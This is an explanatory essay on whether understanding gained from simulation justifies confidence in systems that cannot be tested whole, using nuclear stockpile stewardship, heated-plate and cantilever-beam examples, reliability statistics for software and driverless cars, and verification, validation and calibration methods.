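# Whether understanding gained through simulation raises confidence in untested systems

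## What is an untested system, and what does simulating it involve?

People sometimes have to rely on a machine that nobody has ever run under the conditions that matter. American nuclear warheads are the best-known case. The United States last exploded one on 23 September 1992, in a test called Divider (Martz, 2014). *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) traces the pause to a nine-month moratorium that became law that year and that President Clinton then extended. President Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025, but the following March a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided how to carry out the order (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026).

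The heads of the weapons laboratories still certify the stockpile every year, formally stating that the country can rely on it. They did so again in 2026, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. Miller (2025), a former director of the Livermore laboratory, makes a stronger claim in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, that the weapons programme now understands its weapons more deeply than it ever could while it was exploding them.

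It isn't obvious that understanding the weapons better through simulation justifies more confidence in them. An engineer who comes to understand an old bridge better may learn that it is sounder than she feared, or that it depends on a single bolt nobody has inspected.

From here on, *untested system* means a system that nobody has run as a whole, in its present state, under the conditions in which it must work.

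### Why systems go untested

The warheads go untested because the government's own policy forbids the test, while other systems go untested because the test would destroy them. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a prototype weapons transporter into a barrier, in the second and last full-scale crash test of the programme. The trucks that go on the road will be different ones, which can't be crashed first and used afterwards.

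Some processes are too slow to observe directly. When American nuclear testing stopped, plutonium metal had existed for only about fifty years, so there were no older samples to examine. Reis and colleagues describe how researchers mixed in a faster-decaying isotope of plutonium to make samples that aged more quickly. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years, longer than plutonium metal had existed at the time.

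Other conditions are too rare to wait for. A dam built to survive a once-in-ten-thousand-years earthquake will probably never meet one. Cost rules out other tests. Miller, who argues against a return to nuclear testing, puts the American testing budget of 1985 at $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is half of what the nuclear security agency now spends on all its research, testing and engineering, and he thinks the true cost would be higher. Some conditions can't be reproduced anywhere. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories on the growing use of simulation there mention tests that engineers cannot perform at the conditions of the real application. A Mars lander is an example, since no facility on Earth can put a whole spacecraft through Martian gravity, Martian air and the speed of arrival at once.

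"Untested" is a matter of degree, though. The National Academies count over 1,000 American test explosions since 1945, so the designs behind today's warheads have a long experimental record, even if the ageing warheads in the stockpile do not. Researchers still test parts of warheads constantly. Reis and colleagues describe two kinds of experiment on the primary, the stage that sets off the rest of the weapon. At Los Alamos, researchers implode full-scale assemblies with a substitute metal in place of the plutonium. In Nevada, they implode real plutonium, but too little to sustain a nuclear explosion. Neither kind of experiment implodes a full-scale assembly containing real plutonium. In 2016, researchers still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive drives it inward.

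Even in the testing era, Miller says, with very few exceptions nobody tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like its intended use. Designers modified the device for the test and then inferred how the deployed version would behave. There was always a gap between what they had tested and what they needed to know. The size and kind of the gap have since changed, and so has the share that simulation has to fill.

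### From physics to numbers: a heated plate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a computer program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. A flat plate illustrates this more clearly than a warhead. Heat enters through one face, the other face is insulated, and the task is to find how hot each face gets.

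It starts with physical theory. Heat flows from hotter material to colder, faster where the temperature falls more steeply. And energy is conserved, so whatever flows into a thin layer and doesn't flow out again warms that layer up. Together these two statements give an equation for the temperature T at depth x and time t:

ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x²

Here k is the conductivity of the material, ρ its density and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree. The equation simplifies the problem by ignoring sideways heat flow, which *On the Formalization of the Heat Conduction Problem in HOL* (2022) allows only where that flow is negligible. It also treats k as a constant, which will matter below.

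A computer can't handle a continuous plate, so the next step is *discretisation*: the programmer cuts the plate into thin layers of thickness Δx and time into short steps Δt. The equation then turns into a rule for updating each layer from its two neighbours:

new T = T + F × (T of left neighbour − 2T + T of right neighbour), where F = kΔt/(ρcΔx²)

Suppose a layer at 400 kelvin sits between two layers at 300. With F = 0.25, the rule brings it down to 350, which is reasonable. With F = 1, the rule brings it down to 200, colder than either neighbour, which is physically absurd. Over many steps, such errors grow until the results are useless. To avoid this, F has to stay at or below one half. That limit comes entirely from how the programmer divided the equation into discrete steps, not from any property of real plates.

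Then somebody writes the rule as code, and somebody, often a different person, supplies the *inputs*. *AeroTherm-GPT* (2026), which presents a language-model tool for heat-shield engineering, includes a worked task with typical inputs. The shield has 15 mm of one material over 20 mm of another, starts at 300 kelvin, and takes a 30-second pulse of heat that peaks at 800 kilowatts per square metre. The property table lists the conductivity of the outer layer, k, as 2150, in a column headed "k × 10²". The heading could mean that the entry is a hundred times the true value, which makes k 21.5 watts per metre-kelvin, or that the entry should be multiplied by a hundred, which makes k 215,000. Someone who overlooks the heading would use 2150, roughly the conductivity of diamond. The program will run with any of these three values. With k at 21.5 and layers one millimetre thick, the limit on F allows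 time steps of about 0.04 seconds, so the pulse takes a little over 700 steps.

The output is a temperature for every layer at every step. These temperatures approximate the solution to the original equation, which is itself a description of a plate.

### Checking the plate

*Verification* means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. For the plate this is easy, because an exact answer exists. Kreinovich, in *Interval and p-Box Techniques for Model Validation*, gives the full formula. Once the early transients have faded, it reduces to:

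heated face: T = T₀ + qt/(ρcL) + qL/(3k)

insulated face: T = T₀ + qt/(ρcL) − qL/(6k)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, q the rate of heating per unit area and L the thickness. A correct program should land close to these values, and closer still as the layers get thinner. *A numerical approach for heat flux estimation* (2021) runs this kind of check on a solid block, comparing ever finer grids with an exact solution. The paper calls the exercise validation, although no measurement of a real block enters into it. The vocabulary in this field is a mess, and readers of technical reports should look at what people did rather than at what they called it.

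People mostly write simulations for problems that have no exact answer, but they can check the code on a simplified version that does. *A clear case for dust obscuration of the lunar retroreflectors* (2024) switched off radiation in its heat code to check conduction through a single slab, then added a second slab to check how heat radiates between the two. Such tests catch many mistakes, but they can't rule out one that appears only when all parts of the code run together.

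*Validation* means checking the simulation's results against measurements of the real system to see whether they are accurate enough for a stated use. An error of five degrees may be acceptable for an oven door but not for an atomic clock. A program that accurately solves the wrong equation can pass verification but fail validation.

*Calibration* is the adjustment of parameters until the results match known measurements. Kreinovich does this for each specimen of the plate by searching for the values of k and ρc that minimise the largest mismatch. This is sensible, but the resulting match is weak evidence that the model is right, because the fitting produced it. Fitting can even hide faults, since a slightly wrong ρc will compensate for a bug in the code that loses some of the heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who doubts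 that verification and validation can be cleanly separated, since modellers sometimes choose their equations to cancel discretisation errors.

The usual remedy is to calibrate on one set of measurements, freeze the parameters, and validate on another. *Inverse identification of thermal-radiative parameters for reduced effective-temperature uncertainty* (2026) does this for a model of the heat around an ion clock, keeping the fitted values fixed while comparing predictions with measurements at a lower voltage. In a separate check, with thermometers touching the outside of the vacuum chamber, the model matched the readings at three of four places to within 0.025 degrees. The misfit is useful because it points to a particular assumption. It seems to lie near a bolted joint, where the model assumes perfect thermal contact but real contact depends on roughness and pressure.

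The *tested range* is the set of conditions under which someone has compared the simulation with measurements, and *extrapolation* is using the simulation outside that range. Dowding, Pilch and Hills (2007) set other researchers an extrapolation exercise in *Formulation of the thermal problem*. They provided data on a heated slab and asked whether its surface would stay below a set temperature under conditions that the experiments had not reached. In Kreinovich's account, there were several experiments with gentle heating and one with strong heating, and the required probability of staying below the limit was 99 per cent.

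The model treats k as constant, but in the data the average conductivity rises by about half, from 0.49 at 20 degrees to 0.75 at 1,000. Calibrating on gentle heating therefore gives a k that is too low for strong heating. By the two formulas above, the predicted temperature is then too high at the heated face and too low at the insulated face. This error is on the safe side for the heated face but on the dangerous side for anything attached to the insulated face. It also distorts the *margin*, the distance between expected performance and the point of failure, which for the plate is the number of degrees left below the limit.

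Kreinovich proposes to assume that the model's error grows as a power of the heating rate, estimate that power from the experiments, and use the single strong-heating test to correct it. Other participants used other methods. Hills, Dowding and Swiler, in *Thermal challenge problem*, compared the results and found that the estimated probabilities of failure differed by a factor of ten, even though the system was a slab with an exact formula and everyone had the same data.

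### Confidence and understanding

Each of those teams could have felt equally sure of its answer. *Warranted confidence* is the degree of belief that the evidence supports, which can differ greatly from how confident people feel. Simulations are good at making people feel confident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, programmers often design the display to look like the output of a measuring instrument. A coloured picture of a hot plate looks the same whether k was 21.5 or 2150. Large programs add *epistemic opacity*, which means that their users do not, or cannot, know and check all the steps that matter. Nobody can redo a warhead simulation by hand, as they could the plate calculation. Miller names overconfidence as the major risk for the weapons laboratories, and he suspects that a few demonstration explosions could make it worse, since they would probably succeed.

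Prediction also differs from understanding. Someone can use a table of past measurements to predict the temperature of a plate quite well without knowing why it has that temperature. *Understanding* here means a grasp of what a system's behaviour depends on, which people show by correctly answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands the plate knows that doubling its thickness will eventually double the temperature difference between its faces.

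A case in *TRR* (2026), which describes a heat simulator for robots, shows how a model can match what people observe and still get such questions wrong. An 80-degree heater warms a piece of material, in one version for a twentieth of a second and in another for three minutes. Afterwards the surface temperature can be the same in both, while the heat stored underneath is very different. A simplified model that gives the whole piece one uniform temperature can match the surface by construction. When the researchers used it to predict the peak temperature in a later contact, it misjudged safety against a 34-degree limit in 12 of 24 cases. A model that kept track of the layers made no such errors. (All of this compares computations with one another, so it doesn't show that the layered model is right about real materials.)

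Full nuclear tests had a similar limitation. According to Miller, they let designers infer the yield and some other gross features, but seldom revealed why a device had worked.

### Running the real thing in a staged world

Simulating a system is different from running the real system in *simulated surroundings*, or an artificial setting. Sandia drove a real truck carrying mock-up weapons into a barrier in a staged crash. In a press statement reported by Lee, Sandia's crash-test lead said the data will go into a modelling tool for analysing many other crashes. In those crashes, the truck will also be a set of equations.

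A simulation may misdescribe the truck, the crash or both. In a staged crash nobody has to describe the truck, but the barrier, speed and cargo may not resemble those of a real accident, and the prototype may not resemble the trucks that will carry the weapons. When the system is itself software, such as the program that steers a driverless car, the two methods are easy to confuse because both happen inside a computer. The program driving down a simulated street can be the same one that will later drive the car.

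## How much confidence can tests alone give?

People turn to simulation when they can't run enough tests, so it helps to know how much confidence the tests would have given. The case where a system passes every test is the easiest to work out and the most favourable.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that no use affects any other. The chance of one success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable fluke. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would make the run less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

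p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n clean tests they can then say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below this value.

After one successful test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.95, so one success can't rule out a system that fails nine times in ten. Ten successes with no failures lower the bound to about 0.26, and 59 lower it to just under 0.05. Engineers also use the figure of 59 in reactor licensing, for runs of a simulation. For a large number of successes n, the bound is close to 3/n, so making it ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Designers exploded only a small number of warheads of any one type, so counting successes supports only weak claims about warheads.

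The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system is good enough. Whatever the system's true failure probability, the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a bound below it.

### A billion hours

American aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). An airliner also has many critical systems. By the formula above, showing that one system meets the requirement takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years if only one copy is tested.

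Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

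They also considered running tests faster than real time, which works for some systems. A program that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each one could complete the required testing in about 16 days. But a flight-control program takes ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Engineers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to Nagel and Skrivan's experimental measurements of a program's failure rate after successive repairs. If the trend held, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

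Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the versions fail, which is hard to establish by testing. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, any given pair will fail together about once in ten billion hours, or about once in three billion hours across the three pairs. If joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

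The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, where they complain that readers had credited them with hard limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

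### Driving to a safety record

Driverless cars have a lower safety target, because human drivers have fatal crashes fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

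That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the testers would need to see about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take longer to test. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so testers can learn something useful about those from a few million miles.

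Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, counted over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. That distance is now achievable, but Waymo covered it with cars already in service, while Kalra and Paddock were asking what testing could prove before release. Waymo also makes a different kind of claim in its headline result, reporting 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. This is strong evidence about those crashes taken together, but it doesn't give a separate bound on deaths.

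### What the assessor already believed

To say how probable it is that a system is good enough, an assessor also has to say how probable that was before the tests. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the tests are the odds before them multiplied by how many times more likely the results are if the system is good enough than if it is not.

Suppose a valve is either sound, failing once in a thousand uses, or defective, failing once in five. It passes ten tests. A sound valve would pass all ten 99 per cent of the time and a defective one 11 per cent, so the odds that it is sound go up about ninefold. After the same ten tests, someone who began at even odds is 90 per cent sure the valve is sound, while someone who began by giving it one chance in ten is only 51 per cent sure.

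Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate. For an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that the program survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion, the assessor has to observe a billion. Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed, but only if it is very strong. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe, before testing starts, that the system will run that long without failure.

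Simulation can supply some of that prior belief, as can experience with similar designs, but someone has to justify the belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, and show that an assessor with no other knowledge should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. After six successes out of six, that chance is 7/8. The same arithmetic would apply to a team whose simulations had been right six times out of six, but only if the seventh case resembled the others.

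### Assuming as little as possible

A full Bayesian calculation needs a whole curve of prior belief, with a weight for every possible failure probability. Hardly anyone can defend such a curve in detail. Since 2011, Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have developed an alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can support. For example, she might say only that she is 90 per cent sure the failure probability is below one in 10,000. Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests. Anyone who accepts her statement and the statistical model will therefore have at least that much confidence.

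Strigini and Povyakalo treated a case in which the assessor states only a probability that the program has no faults at all. Say she puts it at 50 per cent, and the program then handles n demands without failing. How likely is it to handle n more? If the program does have faults, call its chance of getting through n demands u. The answer is then:

(0.5 + 0.5u²) / (0.5 + 0.5u)

The assessor doesn't know u, so she uses the value that makes the answer smallest, which is about 0.41 and gives 83 per cent. The worst case is a program good enough to have a fair chance of passing the test but bad enough that it will probably fail in the next n demands. A terrible program would have failed already. If she were 90 per cent sure of perfection, the minimum would be 97 per cent, and if she were 10 per cent sure, it would be 48 per cent.

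A single failure proves that the program has faults, and since she said nothing about how bad a faulty program might be, the minimum drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution for any number of failures in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, and they regard zero as the right answer here. To get a minimum above zero, she needs evidence that the program is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

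Salako and Muhammad also show how many more tests are needed under more cautious assumptions. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from zero to one as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept the total weight that this prior gives to each of three ranges, but dropped the assumption that the weight is spread evenly within them. This raised the requirement by at least 34,000 demands, to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divided the ranges. If one failure has occurred, the totals are 9,229 demands for the uniform prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 for the cautious ones.

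*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, shows that no single prior is the worst for every question. An assessor who finds the worst prior for one question and reuses it for another will be too optimistic.

### What the figures take for granted

Most of these calculations treat the tests as independent trials. But running a program 59 times on the same input usually amounts to one test, and ten rockets with propellant from the same batch may all have the same defect or all lack it. Recent work on conservative inference, including *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), drops this assumption and lets the assessor express doubt about independence. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can change the answer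 significantly.

The system also has to stay the same. A repair produces a system that nobody has tested, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm. They report that in some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that after a failure and a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair achieved nothing than to throw away the old record and start counting again. Hardware, such as an ageing warhead, changes even if nobody touches it.

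Finally, the test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all American roads, while Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, which is fair, but the result doesn't carry over to a mountain road in snow.

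Cheap computing hasn't removed this problem. Engineers can now run enormous numbers of tests on emulators, programs that imitate the machine the software will run on. As Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, the doubts then shift to the set-up that feeds in the tests and to the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is correct.

A count of successful tests can't establish these assumptions by itself. People accept them because they know something about how the system works and where it will operate, so even a conclusion based on tests depends partly on understanding.

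### What one full test can do

Under the zero-failure formula, one passed test provides almost no evidence that a system is reliable. Yet engineers who have never run their system as a whole badly want to run it once, with good reason.

In Nagel and Skrivan's experiment, an early version of the program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs. Further repairs reduced the failure rate to 11 per cent and then to 0.3 per cent. Large faults show up first, and almost any single input would have exposed the fault in the early version. If engineers see a 5 per cent chance that their system contains a fault that severe, and otherwise expect it to work, one success cuts that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the possible fault would instead cause failure once in a hundred uses, one success leaves the chance at almost 5 per cent.

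A full test can reveal a mistake that nobody suspected, because it runs everything together, including whatever nobody wrote down. Engineers use calculations and tests of separate parts to look for problems that somebody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers often derive their reliability models directly from the design, so the models miss errors such as an omission in the specification. A simulation built from the same design can miss them too.

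A failure would be even more informative. If the designers claim one failure in 10,000 uses and the system fails the first time, most people would conclude that the claim was wrong, not that a one-in-10,000 accident had happened. A second test protects much less against gross blunders, because the first would already have revealed nearly all of them.

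## How can a simulation justify a belief about conditions nobody has tested?

Suppose a hollow steel beam sticks out from a wall, clamped at one end. An engineer's simulation predicts that a one-tonne weight hung from the free end will make it sag by 102 millimetres. She hangs the weight and measures a sag of 100 millimetres. The simulation also predicts a sag of 204 millimetres for two tonnes, a load nobody has hung from the beam. What would justify her in believing this second prediction?

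Getting from the program's output to the real beam takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The code has to be correct, and dividing the beam into pieces must introduce little numerical error. She can check the code against exact answers, as with the heated plate, and check the numerical error by using smaller pieces until the answer barely changes. She also needs the right inputs, such as the stiffness of the steel and the thickness of the walls. That takes measurements, and then more runs with slightly different inputs to see how much the sag changes.

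The equations also have to include everything that substantially affects the sag, and only measurements of real beams can show that they do. Those measurements have to be relevant to the load she cares about, which is two tonnes rather than one.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) has a similar list of what can go wrong, but adds that analysts can run a slow simulation at only a few settings and have to estimate its results at the others.

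If the engineer is 95 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 77 per cent. If she is nearly certain of the first four but gives relevance a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold is about 50 per cent. A bigger computer would reduce the numerical error but would barely change that figure.

Even the numerical part can be hard. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, collected published simulations of flow past a circular cylinder, a standard test case. For the same flow conditions, the computed drag coefficient ranged from 0.6 to 1.8, and the more detailed models did not agree any better. One difficulty is that in many turbulence models a finer grid also changes the equations, so nobody can tell numerical error from modelling error. To separate the two, Pereira and colleagues keep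 the equations fixed while they refine the grid, and let the model resolve smaller eddies as a separate step.

They suggest using this method even when there is no experiment to compare with, taking the fully refined result as the reference. That is reasonable for turbulence if the basic equations of fluid flow are sound and only the approximations are in doubt. It wouldn't help the engineer if her equations ignored that overloaded steel bends permanently, because her results would converge on the wrong answer.

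### One comparison in numbers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a standard method for comparing a simulation with a measurement in V&V 20, the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009). The method also works for beams. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a hollow, tapered beam clamped at one end.

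The method starts with the comparison error, which is the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D = 102 − 100 = 2

Some of this difference may have nothing to do with the physics in the model. Say the numerical uncertainty is 1 millimetre, the uncertainty from the inputs is 2, and the uncertainty of the measurement is 2. If these are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

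u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²) = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3

The modelling error, the part due to the equations themselves, then probably lies between E − u and E + u, or between −1 and 5 millimetres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval is E ± 2u, or −4 to 8 millimetres. So at one tonne the equations may overstate the sag by as much as 8 millimetres or understate it by as much as 4.

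Since E is smaller than u, the model may still be wrong by an amount too small for this experiment to detect. A worse measurement makes agreement easier to get. If the engineer had used a ruler with an uncertainty of 10 millimetres, u would be about 10, and the simulation could be off by 9 without anyone noticing. The National Research Council also warns that people tend to miss sources of error when they work out an instrument's accuracy on paper, and it recommends repeating measurements under the same conditions. Repetition reveals scatter, but not a bias that affects every measurement in the same way, such as the error from a slow stopwatch.

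V&V 20 deals mainly with single numbers and with uncertainty from lack of knowledge. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, ASME's companion standard for solid mechanics puts more weight on real variation between specimens and compares whole distributions. That makes it more suitable for assessing a batch of beams that differ slightly from one another.

If the numerical and input uncertainties grow in proportion to the load, they become 2 and 4 millimetres at two tonnes, so the prediction is 204 millimetres, give or take about 4.5. But that range only describes how precisely she knows what her equations imply. She has no D at two tonnes, and therefore no E, and as Pereira and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate a validation uncertainty without a reference experiment.

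Two beams could both sag by exactly 100 millimetres under one tonne but by different amounts under two. The first stays springy and sags by 200 millimetres under two tonnes. The steel in the second starts to yield, or bend permanently, at a tonne and a half, and under two tonnes the beam sags by 260. The comparison at one tonne gives E = 2 and u = 3 for both beams. At two tonnes the simulation is 4 millimetres too high for the first beam and 56 too low for the second, and the engineer cannot tell from E and u which beam she has.

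### Adding a term for the model's own error

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed including the model's error in the calculation explicitly. In its simplest form, the idea is:

measurement = simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions, such as the load, θ for the uncertain inputs, and ε for the measurement error. The new term, δ, is the *model discrepancy*, the gap between simulation and reality that would remain even with the best possible inputs. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) uses a closely related quantity that combines δ and ε.

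Nobody has a formula for δ, so statisticians usually treat it as an unknown smooth curve. They state in advance how large it is likely to be and how quickly it is likely to change, then use the measurements to narrow it down. This works well inside the tested range. The National Research Council says that if a simulation is consistently 10 per cent too low, analysts can raise its predictions by 10 per cent.

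Suppose the engineer finds that her simulation is 1 millimetre too high at half a tonne and 2 millimetres too high at one tonne. Then δ is −1 and −2, and −1.5 is a sensible guess for three-quarters of a tonne. At two tonnes, a straight line through these points gives −4, which lowers the prediction to 200. For the beam that yields, δ follows the same line up to a tonne and a half and then rises sharply to +56, so her data from half a tonne and one tonne fit both curves equally well.

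For conditions far from those measured, the usual statistical model relies on the statistician's initial assumptions, which may be good but don't come from the measurements. If she assumed discrepancies of about 5 millimetres, the model will give an uncertainty of about 5 millimetres at two tonnes, and a discrepancy of 56 millimetres will look practically impossible.

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) also include uncertainty about the form of the model in the uncertainty of a prediction. This is better than leaving it out, but someone still has to justify how much uncertainty to include.

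### How near is near enough?

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) shows the tested range as an area on a plane whose axes are the model's inputs. Each experiment is a point on this plane, and the intended uses cover another area. A prediction for a use inside the tested range is an interpolation rather than an extrapolation.

It can be hard to tell interpolation from extrapolation, as an example from the National Research Council shows. Researchers drop bowling balls, basketballs and baseballs from a tower at heights of up to 60 metres, and use the fall times to calibrate a model with gravity and air resistance. They then want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The height is an extrapolation, but it is less clear whether the change of ball is one too. On a chart of size against density, the softball lies between the three tested balls, so it looks like an interpolation.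 But softballs also differ from the others in smoothness, which affects air resistance and isn't on the chart.

A cautious analyst would trust the model only for the three tested balls between 10 and 60 metres. A bolder one would include any ball within the triangle those three form on the chart. According to the council, how to adjust the prediction and its uncertainty for such extrapolations was an open question. Whether a new case falls inside the tested range depends on which properties matter, and an analyst can chart only the properties she has thought of.

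Predicting a different quantity from the one tested is also a kind of extrapolation. Nguyen, in *Using Computer Simulations for Hypothesis-Testing and Prediction*, distinguishes it from going beyond the tested range, and gives the example of a climate model that researchers check against temperatures and then use to predict rainfall. Similarly, accurate predictions of how far the beam sags don't show that the simulation can predict when it will crack.

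### Testing the parts

To learn about the beam's behavior at two tonnes without loading it that far, the engineer can cut strips from the same steel and pull them until they yield. If the strips are still elastic at twice the stress that the one-tonne weight produces in the beam, the steel shouldn't yield at two tonnes either. The beam hasn't been tested at two tonnes, but its steel has been tested at the stress expected under that load. This is one of the best ways to justify a belief about an untested condition, because it replaces a guess about the discrepancy with a measurement of its possible cause.

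Engineers organise such tests into a *validation hierarchy*. They test materials first, then single components, then assemblies and finally the whole system, comparing the simulation with measurements at each level. Tests at the lower levels are usually cheaper and easier to control, so engineers can run many of them. For an untested system, there are no measurements at the top level to compare with the simulation.

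Testing parts separately leaves untested anything that appears only when they are joined. Tests on strips of steel can't show whether the thin walls of a hollow beam will buckle, because a strip has no walls. Joints are a common source of trouble. The main worked example in ASME's standard is a tube with metal fins that carry heat away. The standard analyses it twice, the second time with a model that includes the contact between fin and tube. Nobody could measure that contact by testing a fin and a tube separately.

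Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, describe how hydrologists measure the properties of rock at a small scale, while their simulations require values for blocks that may be kilometres across. The relation between the two is uncertain and usually unknown. For example, a single crack running between the samples could carry most of the water.

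Tests of parts support a prediction about the whole only if the engineer can also argue that her simulation models the connections between the parts correctly. Sometimes she can test a connection separately, for example by loading the clamp without the beam, but she first has to suspect that she may have modeled the clamp wrongly.

### Why a fit counts for less than a prediction

The engineer calculated 102 millimetres before she measured anything. Suppose instead that she had measured 100 first, got 110 from her simulation, and adjusted the stiffness of the simulated steel until the result was 100. This match would be closer, but it would be much weaker evidence because she adjusted the simulation to produce it.

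By Bayes' rule, matching a measurement supports a model much less if the model was adjusted to fit it than if the model predicted it in advance. An engineer could adjust the stiffness in almost any model of a beam, good or bad, until it gave the measured 100 millimetres, so that match leaves the odds that the model is correct unchanged. She cannot make that adjustment when she predicts the measurement in advance. If a wrong model could predict anything from 50 to 150 millimetres with equal probability, it would have a 6 per cent chance of landing within 3 millimetres of the measurement, while a correct model with an uncertainty of 3 millimetres would do so about 68 per cent of the time. A match that close therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the model by about eleven.

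But that elevenfold gain is only over models that might have failed the test at one tonne. A model in which the beam stays elastic and one in which it yields at a tonne and a half would both have passed, so their relative odds haven't changed. The philosopher Wendy Parker recommends asking whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks too many evaluations of simulations do little more than compare the output with the data.

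Measurements can still provide some evidence for a calibrated model. If the engineer sets the stiffness using one load, and the same value then gives correct results for five other loads, those five matches count as evidence because any of them could have failed. It matters little whether she took those measurements before or after running the simulation, as long as they did not influence the model. ASME similarly defines a prediction as an output for which the model's developers did not use the corresponding measurement, or for which none exists.

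Keeping test data separate from calibration data is hard in practice. According to Oreskes and colleagues, when hydrologists hold back part of their data to check a model later, the model usually matches it poorly, so they adjust the model again and the held-back data become part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

As with the heated plate, calibration can hide one error by introducing another. Suppose only 80 of the beam's 100 millimetres of sag come from bending. The other 20 come from the clamp, which gives a little and tilts the whole beam. The engineer's simulation has a perfectly rigid clamp, so when she calibrates the simulation, she makes the steel 20 per cent too soft and gets exactly 100 millimetres.

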